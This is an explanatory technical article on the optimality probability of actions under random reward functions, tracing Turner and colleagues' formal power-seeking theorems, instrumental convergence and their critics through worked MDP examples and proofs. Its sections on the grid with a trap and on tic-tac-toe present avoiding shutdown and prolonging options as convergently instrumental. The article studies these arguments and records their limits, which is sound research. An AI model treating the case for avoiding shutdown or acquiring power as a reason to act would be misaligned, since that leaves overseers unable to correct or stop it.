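# The Probability That an Action Is Optimal When the Reward Function Is Random

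## What it means for an action to be probably optimal

The optimality probability of an action is the chance that the action is a best choice when the agent's goal is drawn at random. The possible situations, the actions available in each, and the results of those actions stay fixed. If goals with a combined probability of 70 per cent make it best to turn left at a certain junction, then turning left there has an optimality probability of 0.7. The concept belongs to the theory of sequential decisions. It was introduced to state precisely the claim that some means, such as staying in operation or holding resources, serve most of the goals an artificial agent could have.

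That claim goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. His examples include self-preservation and keeping one's current goals. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Hardly anyone would say that a typical person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing it helps with nearly everything else they want.

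Bostrom's sentence combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will pursue. Recent authors often state only the claim about usefulness, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) documents this with formulations by Adam Bales, Leonard Dung and Richard Ngo. But the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs a claim about what agents will pursue and how far they will pursue it. Optimality probability is a strict measure of usefulness. If an action helps with a goal but some alternative helps more, that goal adds nothing to the action's optimality probability.

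Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the first attempt to express the thesis mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, calling the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it, their model divides the environment into regions and has the agent allocate resources across them, with particular rules for how resources at one time produce more at the next. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that the model must include resources from the start. Their environments contain only states, actions and rewards, and a goal may reward any state. The question about convergent means then becomes what share of goals makes a given action optimal.

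### States, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

In a simple example, a robot can be at a dock, on a path or in a field. It has two actions: stay, which keeps it where it is, and advance, which moves it from the dock to the path or from the path to the field. Once in the field, the robot remains there whichever action it takes, which makes the field a terminal state. Each action in this example has a certain outcome, but the same definitions also cover environments where outcomes are random.

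A reward function assigns a number to each state to represent the agent's goal. At every time step, including the first, the robot receives the reward for its current state. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 1/2, a reward of 8 three steps ahead is worth 1 now. When γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future dominate.

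A policy is a rule that assigns one action to each state. The robot has two choices in each of three places, so it has eight policies, but starting from the dock they produce only three different behaviors. The robot can stay at the dock, move to the path and stay there, or go through the path to the field. An optimal policy for a reward function earns the most discounted reward possible from every state. In a finite MDP, every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and some have several.

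### Value as visits multiplied by rewards

Reasoning about all goals at once requires a way to separate what a policy does from what the agent wants, such as the visit distribution. Given a policy and a starting state, the visit distribution lists the discounted count of time steps the agent spends in each state. If chance plays a part, these are expected counts.

From the dock, the robot's three courses have these visit distributions, in the order dock, path, field:

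- remaining at the dock: 1/(1−γ), 0, 0
- settling on the path: 1, γ/(1−γ), 0
- settling in the field: 1, γ, γ²/(1−γ)

Each list sums to 1/(1−γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at every step. At γ = 1/2 the lists are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1/2, 1/2).

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's count times its reward. In symbols, V = f · r, where f is the visit distribution and r is the reward function written as a list of numbers. The environment, the policy and the discount rate determine f, and the goal affects the value only through r. A policy's value is therefore linear in the rewards. If one state's reward rises by 1, the value rises by the count for that state, whatever the other rewards are. The best attainable value is less simple because it is the largest of several such linear functions, and which one is largest can change as the rewards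 change.

### The definition

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of action a in state s, at discount rate γ, as follows:

P(s, a, γ) is the probability that some optimal policy takes action a in state s at discount rate γ, when the reward function R is drawn at random from the distribution D.

D can be any distribution. It may treat all states alike or favour one of them, and it may make one state's reward depend on another's. Turner and colleagues interpret D as prior beliefs, such as those of someone about to deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, or of someone reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet.

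Suppose the robot has only three possible goals under D. The table gives their probabilities and the value of each course from the dock at γ = 1/2.

| Rewards (dock, path, field) | Probability | Remain at dock | Settle on path | Settle in field | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | stay |
| 2, 6, 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 5.5 | advance |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | either |

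Staying at the dock is optimal for the goals in the top and bottom rows, so its optimality probability is 0.7, while that of advancing is 0.5. If the discount rate γ rises to 0.9, then under the goal in the top row, remaining at the dock is worth 40 and settling in the field is worth 45.4, so advancing becomes the only optimal action for that goal. The optimal actions for the other two goals stay the same, and the probabilities become 0.2 for staying and 1 for advancing. The environment and the beliefs about goals have not changed, so optimality probability depends on the discount rate as well as on the distribution over goals.

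### Regions of reward space

Three goals fit into a table, but most distributions of interest spread over infinitely many. Linearity makes these manageable too. Treat each reward function as a point in a space with one axis per state, so that the robot's possible goals fill ordinary three-dimensional space. Remaining at the dock is optimal from the dock when it does at least as well as each of the other two courses. Writing out the values and cancelling common terms leaves two conditions:

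R(dock) ≥ R(path), and R(dock) ≥ (1−γ) · R(path) + γ · R(field).

The boundary of each condition is a flat plane through the origin, and the goals that satisfy both form a wedge. Advancing is optimal in two adjoining regions of the space. In the first, the path has the highest reward of the three places (ties included), so the robot should stay there. In the second, the field's reward is at least the path's, and the weighted average (1−γ) · R(path) + γ · R(field) is at least R(dock), so the robot should continue to the field. The optimality probability of advancing is the probability that D assigns to the two regions together.

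The same construction works in any finite MDP for γ strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function if its visit distribution, multiplied by the rewards, gives at least as high a value as every other policy's from every state. These conditions form a finite list of linear inequalities, which define a region of reward functions for each policy. An action's optimality probability is the probability that the reward function falls in the union of the regions for policies that take the action. Turner and colleagues prove that this equals the probability that the best value among visit distributions that use the action matches the best value among all visit distributions.

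Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which actions are optimal, so every region stays the same.

Each policy's region is convex, which means that a policy optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for any mixture of them. The union of regions that belongs to an action need not be convex. Take γ = 1/2 and two possible goals, with rewards (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 7). Remaining at the dock is worth 6 under both. Settling on the path is worth 7 under the first goal, and settling in the field is worth 6.5 under the second, so advancing is best either way. The average of the two goals is (3, 2, 3.5), under which remaining at the dock is worth 6 and the best alternative only 5.75. If D gives each goal a probability of one half, advancing has an optimality probability of 1, but a robot that did not know which goal was its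 own, and had no way to find out, would do best to stay. Optimality probability describes an onlooker's uncertainty about an agent that knows its own goal.

Some courses of action are optimal for only a negligible set of reward functions. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them forever never earns more than staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated. A dominated course can tie for best, but it is not the single best for any reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that its optimality probability is zero under any continuous distribution over reward functions.

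### Ties, certainty and margins

In the table, the probabilities of staying and advancing add up to 1.2 because every course in the bottom row is worth 6. An action counts as optimal if some optimal policy takes it, so a tie counts fully toward the probability of each tied action. Under a continuous distribution, ties between different visit distributions have probability zero, because they occur only on the planes that separate regions, and a plane has no volume. Two actions still tie if they lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and each then has the full optimality probability of going there.

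Published figures do not always follow this convention. For one environment with three courses of action and rewards of either 0 or 1, Turner gives probabilities of 10/24, 7/24 and 7/24. These sum to 1, which means Turner split each tie among the tied courses. Counting every tie in full, as the definition requires, gives 9/16, 8/16 and 8/16, which keeps the same order but halves the gap between the first course and the other two.

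If D assigns probability 1 to a single reward function, every optimality probability is 0 or 1, because an action either is optimal for that reward function or is not. Someone who wants a particular action to be optimal can always pick a reward function that makes it so. A comparison between actions is therefore informative about the environment only if it holds across a reasonable range of distributions. This is why Turner and colleagues also compare actions over all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

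Even under a distribution that everyone accepts, optimality probability measures how often an action is best, but not by how much. Suppose that, at γ = 1/2, the robot has the rewards (1, 1.01, 0) with probability 0.99 and (1000, 0, 0) with probability 0.01. Advancing has an optimality probability of 0.99. In those cases it gains 0.01 over staying, and in the remaining one per cent it loses 1000. There is some reason to ignore such margins when they come from different goals. The units of a reward function are arbitrary, so a loss of 1000 under one goal can't be compared with a gain of 0.01 under another unless someone supplies a common scale. Margins within a single goal are harder to ignore. An agent that chooses well but imperfectly may miss an advantage of half a per cent, yet optimality probability counts that advantage like any other.

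An action can be more likely to be optimal than any other action and still probably not be optimal. Turner gives an environment in which going right has the highest probability of being optimal, but that probability is only 2/5.

### Discount rates of 0 and 1

The discount rates γ = 0 and γ = 1 need separate treatment. At γ = 0, only the reward of the agent's current state counts, so every policy earns the same reward and every action is optimal. At γ = 1, the total reward usually grows without bound, so comparing policies by their totals makes no sense.

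Turner and colleagues therefore define the optimal policies at γ = 0 and γ = 1 as limits. The optimal policies at γ = 0 are those optimal for all sufficiently small positive γ. They maximize the expected reward at the next step, break ties by the expected reward at the step after that, and so on. If the rewards are 4 at the dock, 4 on the path and 5 in the field, staying at the dock and advancing to the path both give 4 at the next step, but only advancing makes the 5 reachable at the step after, so only advancing is optimal in the limit. The optimal policies at γ = 1 are those optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Turner notes the parallel with Blackwell optimality, an established criterion for decisions in which the far future matters.

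These limits exist because, for a fixed reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ moves from 0 to 1, so it stops changing close to either end. Under the goal in the top row of the table, the optimal action at the dock changes once, at γ = 3/4. Staying is optimal below that value, advancing is optimal above it, and the two tie at exactly 3/4. Across all three goals, the probability that staying is optimal approaches 0.7 as γ approaches 0 and 0.2 as γ approaches 1. For advancing, the corresponding limits are 0.5 and 1.

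The discount rate at which a goal settles depends on the goal. If the rewards are x at the dock, 0 on the path and 1 in the field, with x between 0 and 1, the optimal action switches from staying to advancing at γ = x. Because x can be arbitrarily close to 1, no discount rate below 1 settles all such goals. Turner and colleagues show, however, that for any D, the probability of drawing an unsettled goal approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so the optimality probabilities also converge. If D is continuous, they change smoothly with γ, without the jumps that a short list of goals produces.

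### Estimating the probability by sampling

Computing an optimality probability exactly means measuring the weight of a region with as many dimensions as the environment has states. Beyond a handful of states, it is usually easier to estimate it:

1. Draw a reward function from D.
2. Solve the MDP for that reward function, at the chosen γ.
3. Record every action that is optimal in the state of interest.
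4. Repeat many times, and divide each action's tally by the number of draws.

The second step can use standard dynamic programming methods, which find the optimal value of every state without listing all policies. Listing them quickly becomes impractical, since two actions in each of twenty states already give more than a million policies. An action is optimal in a state if it attains that state's optimal value. The standard error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. With 10,000 independent draws, it is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of states.

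Computer arithmetic rounds, so two courses of action with exactly the same value may come out slightly different, and the program has to treat very small differences as ties. This rarely affects the result under a continuous distribution. But ties are common when rewards can only be 0 or 1, and a program that breaks each tie in favour of whichever action it checks first will report the wrong probabilities.

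Turner and colleagues point to published code that computes optimality probabilities in small deterministic environments when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

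## Candy now or wait: calculating with independent rewards

In a very small environment, algebra can replace sampling. Turner and Riggs (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, use an agent that begins in a state called start. It can either take candy, which is a terminal state, or move to a state called wait. From wait it must go to one of two other terminal states, chocolate or a hug. The rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution. Here that is the uniform distribution on [0, 1], under which every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

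### When candy is the better choice

A terminal state pays its reward at every step from the agent's arrival onwards. An agent that takes candy therefore collects R(candy) at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and since γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), those payments are worth γ/(1−γ) times R(candy). An agent that waits collects R(wait) once and then the reward of its final state forever. Because it knows its own goal, it picks the better of chocolate and the hug. The two courses are worth:

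- candy: R(start) + γ/(1−γ) · R(candy)
- waiting: R(start) + γ · R(wait) + γ²/(1−γ) · max(R(chocolate), R(hug))

R(start) appears in both and cancels. Multiplying what remains by (1−γ)/γ shows that candy is optimal exactly when

R(candy) ≥ (1−γ) · R(wait) + γ · max(R(chocolate), R(hug)).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the reward for wait and the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. For an impatient agent, almost all the weight is on wait, and it shifts to the later reward as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for candy, 0.2 for wait, 0.3 for chocolate and 0.8 for the hug. The right-hand side is then 0.2 + 0.6γ, so candy is optimal up to γ = 2/3 and waiting is optimal above that.

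This comparison holds only if terminal states give their rewards forever. If each terminal state gave its reward only once, the condition would become R(candy) ≥ R(wait) + γ · max(R(chocolate), R(hug)). Waiting would then have an advantage because it collects two rewards instead of one, and candy's optimality probability would fall to 1/12 as γ approaches 1.

### From the condition to the probability

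We write X for the right-hand side of the condition. X is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is also between 0 and 1, and it is independent of R(candy). Since R(candy) is uniform, it is at least any fixed x in that range with probability 1 − x. Averaging this over the possible values of X gives the probability that candy is optimal, which is 1 minus the mean of X.

The mean of R(wait) is 1/2. The better of chocolate and the hug has a higher mean, because a low draw for one doesn't matter if the other is high. The larger of two draws is below x only when both are, which has probability x². It therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − x², and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives its mean, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A symmetry argument gives the same number. A third uniform draw is the largest of the three with probability 1/3. This probability also equals 1 minus the mean of the larger of the first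 two, so that mean must be 2/3. The same reasoning gives a mean of n/(n+1) for the largest of n draws.

The mean of X is thus (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6, and

P(candy is optimal) = 1/2 − γ/6.

The probability that candy is optimal falls linearly from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 1/3 at γ = 1, while the probability for waiting rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At γ = 0.9, candy is optimal for 35 per cent of reward functions. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early version of Turner's paper with Smith and colleagues, gives the same result as (3−γ)/6 for the branch with one terminal state and (3+γ)/12 for each of the two paths on the other branch.

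The drop of 1/6 is the net result of switches in both directions. As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, the optimal action switches from candy to waiting for a quarter of all reward functions, as in the example with the hug at 0.8. It switches from waiting to candy for one in twelve. For example, if the rewards are 0.6 for candy, 0.9 for wait, 0.3 for chocolate and 0.4 for the hug, an impatient agent goes to wait for its high immediate reward, while a patient one chooses candy because chocolate and the hug are both worth less. For the remaining two thirds of reward functions, the optimal action is the same at every discount rate.

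Turner also gave probabilities for this environment when every reward is either 0 or 1, and they are 10/24, 7/24 and 7/24. These do not change with γ, and they match the uniform ones only at γ = 1/2. With only two possible rewards, candy's reward can never fall strictly between wait's and the better final state's, so the optimal course for a given goal never changes with γ. Turner used the contrast to show that one of the paper's theorems needs a continuous distribution. The theorem states that some actions are more likely to be optimal than others exactly when some course's optimality probability varies with γ. With rewards of 0 and 1, some actions are more likely to be optimal even though none of the probabilities vary with γ.

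### Counting terminal states

Suppose wait leads to n terminal states instead of two. The highest of their rewards has mean n/(n+1), and the same calculation gives a probability of 1/2 − γ(n−1)/(2(n+1)) that candy is optimal.

| Terminal states beyond wait | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 17% |
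| 10 | 50% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 1% |

In the last column the probability is 1/(n+1), because a very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, and each of the n+1 terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward. This holds for any continuous distribution, provided the rewards are IID. The middle columns depend on the uniform distribution, and they show that at moderate discount rates, adding options lowers the probability only so far. At γ = 0.5, even with a million terminal states beyond wait, candy would be optimal for about a quarter of reward functions, since its reward only has to exceed the average of the best terminal reward beyond wait and the reward of wait itself, which is a single random draw.

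Turner's 2019 paper proves a general version of the result in the last column. It applies when every course that could be strictly best from the starting state ends with the agent staying in one state forever. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the probability that an optimal course ends in a given group of these final states is the group's size divided by the total number of final states. A group more than K times as large as another is therefore more than K times as likely to contain the agent's final state.

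An eleven-square grid from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a larger example. In the version that Turner and Riggs analyse, the agent can stay on any square, and one square is a trap that it cannot leave. Under the textbook's reward function, the agent earns a reward for reaching a different square, so the optimal policy avoids the trap. If rewards are instead IID, the trap has the highest reward of the eleven squares with probability 1/11. For γ close to 1, avoiding the trap is therefore optimal for about ten elevenths of reward functions, and adding more squares where the agent can stay brings that fraction closer to one.

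Turner and Riggs treat the trap as shutdown and conclude that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. This conclusion depends on describing shutdown as a single state and its alternatives as many states.

### Prolonging a game of tic-tac-toe

In the tic-tac-toe example from the same post, the agent plays noughts against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The opponent's reply is part of the environment, so each of the agent's moves leads directly to the board it will see on its next turn. When the game ends, the agent stays at the final board and receives that board's reward forever. Each board's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. A typical reward function is therefore unrelated to winning, and may well give its highest reward to a board on which the agent has lost.

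In the position that Turner and Riggs examine, one move continues the game and can lead to any of five final boards. Each of the other five moves ends the game immediately, on a different board. All ten final boards are equally likely to have the highest reward, so as γ approaches 1, the move that continues the game is optimal for 50 per cent of reward functions and each game-ending move for 10 per cent.

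So the prolonging move is five times as likely to be optimal as any single alternative, but only as likely as all the alternatives combined. It is the best single move to bet on, even though the odds that the game continues are only even.

Each agent that plays on does so to reach a particular final board that it cannot reach otherwise, not because it values a long game for its own sake. Once it arrives, it has no options left. In the candy example, every agent that waits gives up its choice one step later. Turner and Riggs compare this to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. A commenter on the post suggested a more reassuring interpretation of the same mathematics, in which optimal agents tend to avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that in a branching environment like this one, every policy eventually uses up all its options. The commenter then proposed adding one branch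 that the agent could travel in both directions, and expected it to be the most popular. The theorems on counting final states do not settle that case, because an agent that can come back can reach the same final states whichever way it goes first.

### The early theorems

Turner rewrote the post about a year after it first appeared, to match the version of the paper from late 2020. It summarises two results. The first generalises the tic-tac-toe count:

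Suppose two actions lead to disjoint sets of terminal options, one larger than the other. When γ is close enough to 1, the action leading to the larger set is strictly more likely to be optimal.

Two sets are disjoint if they have no member in common. When they are, an agent whose favourite final state is in one set can reach it through only one of the two actions, so counting final states also counts the goals that favour each action. The strict inequality holds in the limit as γ approaches 1, and because optimality probabilities change continuously with γ, it also holds for all γ near enough to 1. The theorem does not give a threshold. In the candy example every γ above 0 works, but an environment where the larger set can be reached only after a long delay may need a much higher γ.

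The second result does not depend on the agent's patience, but it requires the two sides to be more similar. If two actions lead to disjoint parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, then the action leading to the part with the copy is at least as likely to be optimal at every discount rate. The original candy example does not meet this condition, because an agent in candy stays there from the first step, while an agent in wait has to move on.

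Suppose the environment is changed so that the agent can stay at wait, as it can at candy. For any reward function that makes candy optimal, swapping the rewards of candy and wait makes going to wait optimal, because staying there now earns what candy earned before. With IID rewards, the swap does not change how likely a reward function is, so waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as candy. Under the uniform distribution, candy is optimal in this modified environment with probability 1/2 − γ/4. This falls to 1/4 as γ approaches 1, because each of the four states where the agent can stay is then equally likely to be the best.

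The 2019 paper covers only deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result in a given state. The late 2020 version also allows random transitions. Both versions assume a finite environment that the agent fully observes, and both draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution.

### When both actions lead to the same places

A traveller who must reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible should probably begin by driving to the nearest airport, because most points are not within driving distance. Turner and Riggs use this example to explain convergent means, and then give the traveller a private jet that can take off from anywhere. Driving to the airport is then no longer the usual first step, even though the destinations and goals are the same, because the traveller can reach distant places without it. The number of destinations reachable after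 an action matters only to the extent that the agent needs that action to reach them.

Overlapping sets can even reverse the ranking. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), gave an example in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. College is still open after trade school, so trade school gives access to all three careers and college to only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, trade school is optimal for only one third of students, because it would delay the other two thirds, who should go straight to college.

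This example corrected a claim from earlier that month. Turner's 2019 paper had introduced POWER, which measures a state by the normalised optimal value obtainable from it, averaged over reward functions. With uniform rewards, candy has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a state the agent cannot leave, and wait has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. The paper's final theorem compares the contributions of different courses of action to the POWER of the agent's starting state. If one set of courses contributes 100 times as much as another, it is at least 50 times as likely to contain an optimal course. Turner took this as evidence that far-sighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

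Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with that interpretation. A course's contribution is the probability that it is optimal multiplied by its average normalised value when it is optimal, so calculating the contribution requires already knowing the probability that the theorem is supposed to give. TurnTrout called the relationship "a bit tautological", softened the language of the original post, and gave up the idea that agents simply head for the future states with the most power. The claims about tic-tac-toe still held for very patient agents, because they depend on the distribution of terminal states.

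In the textbook grid, an agent next to the trap can move away and still enter it later, so the two actions do not lead to disjoint sets and the first theorem does not apply. The trap is still the best final state for only one reward function in eleven, and a very patient agent has no reason to enter it under the others. Working out which of the agent's other moves is most often best is harder. Turner and Riggs make the general point that it is easier to show that a small set of terminal options is rarely optimal than to work out what is optimal for most goals.

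### What independence assumes

Counting terminal states to find these probabilities assumes that every reward has the same distribution. If candy's reward always lies between 1 and 2 while all the others lie between 0 and 1, candy is optimal with probability 1, however many terminal states lie beyond wait. Turner wrote in 2019 that without identically distributed rewards "we could not prove much of interest". Turner and Riggs do not expect rewards to be IID in realistic tasks, but defend the assumption as a starting point for a basic theory.

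The result depends on independence as much as on the shared distribution. Suppose that every state's reward is still uniform on [0, 1], but chocolate and the hug always have the same reward, as they might for an agent that values comfort of any kind. The better of the two then averages 1/2 instead of 2/3, and candy's optimality probability is 1/2 at every discount rate. Wait still leads to two terminal states, but having both is worth no more than having one, so the number of terminal states measures the agent's useful choices only if those states can differ in reward.

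In his review of the post, John Wentworth attributed a related difficulty to the model itself. A state in an MDP describes the whole world, so any action that changes anything leads to a different state, and the model has no built-in way to represent a small change. With IID rewards, two worlds that differ by one misplaced chair are as unrelated in value as any other two. Wentworth also found it hard to discuss resources, or agents competing for them, in such a model. In a strategy game, he observed, the long-run state of a complicated map depends mainly on a few resource counts, so agents with different distant aims compete for the same few things. He proposed models that divide the world into separate variables, which could show why certain means are useful for so many goals. Turner agreed with the criticism but still saw value in a notion of power that depends only on how the environment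 works, not on how someone divides it into parts.

In 2023 Turner added a much harsher judgement to the top of the post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He considered the role it gives to reward functions in training badly unrealistic. The independence assumption was no longer the obstacle by then, since a July 2021 note had reported that the theorems hold without it.

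## Left or right at a junction: comparing actions without independent rewards

In the modified candy example, exchanging the rewards of candy and wait turned every reward function that made candy optimal into one that made waiting optimal. This is true however likely each reward function is. Independence was needed only to guarantee that the exchanged reward function was as likely as the original. Turner looked on and off for half a year for a way to drop the assumption before finding that this exchange was enough. The new results compare two actions across all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, but they no longer show which action is more likely to be optimal under each particular distribution.

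### Three exits

Turner and colleagues illustrate the method with an environment of eight states in which every move has a certain outcome. The agent starts at a junction with three exits:

- The left exit leads to the left entrance, and from there the agent goes on to the lower left or the upper left room. It can stay in the lower left room or cross to the upper left one. It cannot stay in the upper left room, which leads only to the lower left.
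- The right exit leads to the right entrance, and from there to the lower right or the upper right room. In either room the agent can stay or cross to the other.
- The remaining exit leads to a terminal state.

The agent can never return to the junction or to an entrance. The two branches differ only in that the agent can stay in the upper right room but not in the upper left one.

For a baseline, suppose the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. As γ approaches 1, the agent goes wherever it can get the highest long-run average reward. In the terminal state, the best average is that state's own reward. On the right, it is the larger of the two rooms' rewards, since the agent can settle in the better room. On the left, call the lower room's reward A and the upper room's B. The agent can stay in the lower room and average A, or alternate between the rooms and average (A + B)/2, so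 the best average is the larger of these.

For each exit, the calculation needs the probability that its offer is at most x. For the terminal state this is x, and for the right branch it is x², as it was for the better of chocolate and the hug. The left branch offers at most x when A ≤ x and A + B ≤ 2x. The area of that region in the unit square is

G(x) = 3x²/2 for x up to 1/2, and G(x) = 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 for x above 1/2.

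The terminal state is the best destination when its reward is some x and both branches offer less. Integrating over x gives

P(terminal) = ∫₀¹ x² · G(x) dx = 3/320 + 217/960 = 113/480,

where the two fractions are the contributions from below and above x = 1/2. Each of the right-hand rooms has the same chance as the terminal state, because all three are single draws that the agent can keep forever. The right exit therefore gets twice as much, 113/240, and the left exit gets the remaining 141/480. In percentages, right is optimal for about 47 per cent of reward functions, left for 29 and the terminal state for 24.

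If the agent could also stay in the upper left room, there would be five equally good places to settle, and the probabilities would be 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Without that room they would be 50, 25 and 25 per cent. A room that the agent can occupy only every other step raises the left branch's probability, but by much less than a room where it can stay. As γ approaches 0, only the reward of the next state counts, and each exit's probability approaches one third.

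### Rearranging the rewards

These figures depend on the distribution. For an observer who is certain that only the left entrance has a reward, left is the only optimal exit. So no theorem can rank right above left under every distribution. Turner and colleagues instead compare distributions in groups.

A permutation of the states sends each state to a state, with no two going to the same one. Applying it to a reward function moves the rewards along with the states. For example, if the permutation sends the lower left room to the terminal state, the terminal state receives the reward that the lower left room had. Applying it to a distribution over reward functions does this to every reward function that the distribution might produce.

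An involution is a permutation that undoes itself when applied twice. It exchanges some pairs of states and leaves the others where they are.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting its rewards among the states. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions made by the same permutations. If eight states all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each state that could have the 1. A distribution with IID rewards has an orbit of one, because permuting independent draws from the same distribution doesn't change their joint distribution.

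Say that a distribution favours right over left when right has the higher optimality probability. The definition of "most" is then:

An inequality between two quantities holds for most distributions if every orbit has at least as many members that satisfy the strict inequality as members that satisfy its reverse.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit, where a member abstains if the two sides are equal for it. In every orbit, at least as many members must satisfy the inequality as satisfy its reverse. At least half of every orbit therefore satisfies the weak inequality, with "at least as large" in place of "larger". If an orbit has only one member, that member must satisfy the weak inequality, which gives the theorem for IID rewards as a special case.

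### The proposition and its two conditions

Proposition 6.9 in the paper has one part about POWER and one about optimality. The part about optimality compares two actions, a and b, that are available in the same state:

Suppose an agent can take action a or action b in some state, and the visit distributions available after a include a copy of those available after b. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b from this state only by taking a, b or an action with the same effects as one of them. Then, at every discount rate from 0 to 1, a is at least as likely to be optimal as b for most distributions over reward functions.

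To "contain a copy" means that some involution turns every visit distribution available after b into one available after a. At the junction, take right for a and left for b. The involution exchanges the two entrances, the two lower rooms and the two upper rooms, and leaves the junction and the terminal state alone. Each course on the left then has a twin on the right:

| After the left entrance | Twin after the right entrance |
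|---|---|
| lower left forever | lower right forever |
| lower left, then alternate | lower right, then alternate |
| upper left, then lower left forever | upper right, then lower right forever |
| upper left, then alternate | upper right, then alternate |
| no counterpart | upper right forever |
| no counterpart | lower right, then upper right forever |

The condition is strict because the copy has to match the discounted counts exactly. If the right exit led through one extra corridor before the entrance, the agent would reach both right-hand rooms a step later. No relabelling of states would then turn every left course into a right one. For example, going to the lower left room and staying there would have no counterpart on the right, so the proposition would not apply. Random transitions make the condition harder to meet too, because their probabilities also have to match. Turner and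 colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy, and their theorems about average reward require weaker conditions.

The result fails without the condition on access. Suppose the junction had one more exit, leading straight to the lower right room. The right exit would still offer a copy of everything on the left. With IID uniform rewards and γ near 1, the best place to settle would still be on the right for 47 per cent of reward functions. But the agent would use the right entrance only when the entrance had a higher reward than the lower right room. Right would therefore be optimal for about 18 per cent of all reward functions, while left would still be optimal for 29 per cent. An IID distribution is the only member of its orbit, so left would be more likely than right to be optimal throughout that orbit.

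### The proof

The proof for the junction contains every idea in the general proof. Let φ be the involution just described, and let φR be the reward function it makes from R. Fix a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Let left(R), right(R) and end(R) be the best value the agent can get through each exit under R.

1. A course's value is its visit counts multiplied by the rewards. The involution moves counts and rewards together, so a left course under R has the same value as its right-hand twin under φR. The agent may have something better still on the right, so right(φR) ≥ left(R).
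2. The same argument applies when φR is the starting point. Since φ undoes itself, exchanging the rewards of φR gives back R, and so right(R) ≥ left(φR).
3. An agent that takes the terminal exit visits only states that φ leaves alone, so end(φR) = end(R).
4. Now suppose left is optimal for R, which means that left(R) is at least right(R) and at least end(R). Then right(φR) ≥ left(R) ≥ right(R) ≥ left(φR). Also right(φR) ≥ left(R) ≥ end(R) = end(φR). So right is optimal for φR.
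5. Draw R from a distribution D, and write φD for the distribution that φR then has. By step 4, right is at least as likely to be optimal under φD as left is under D. Starting from φD instead shows that right is at least as likely to be optimal under D as left is under φD.
6. If D favours left, then the probability of right under φD is at least that of left under D. This exceeds the probability of right under D, which is at least that of left under φD. So φD favours right.
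7. Two different distributions never become the same one, because a second exchange would have to turn that one distribution back into both of them. Every member of an orbit that favours left therefore has its own partner in the orbit that favours right, and the members that favour right are at least as numerous.

The inequalities in step 5 hold at every discount rate between 0 and 1, so they also hold in the limits that define optimality at 0 and 1.

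Step 2 is why the permutation must be an involution. If it did not undo itself, step 1 would still hold, but the inequality for the way back might not. Step 3 uses the condition on access, which requires courses through any other exit to avoid the states that the involution moves. In the general proof, Turner and colleagues first replace the involution with one that leaves every state outside the two branches in place.

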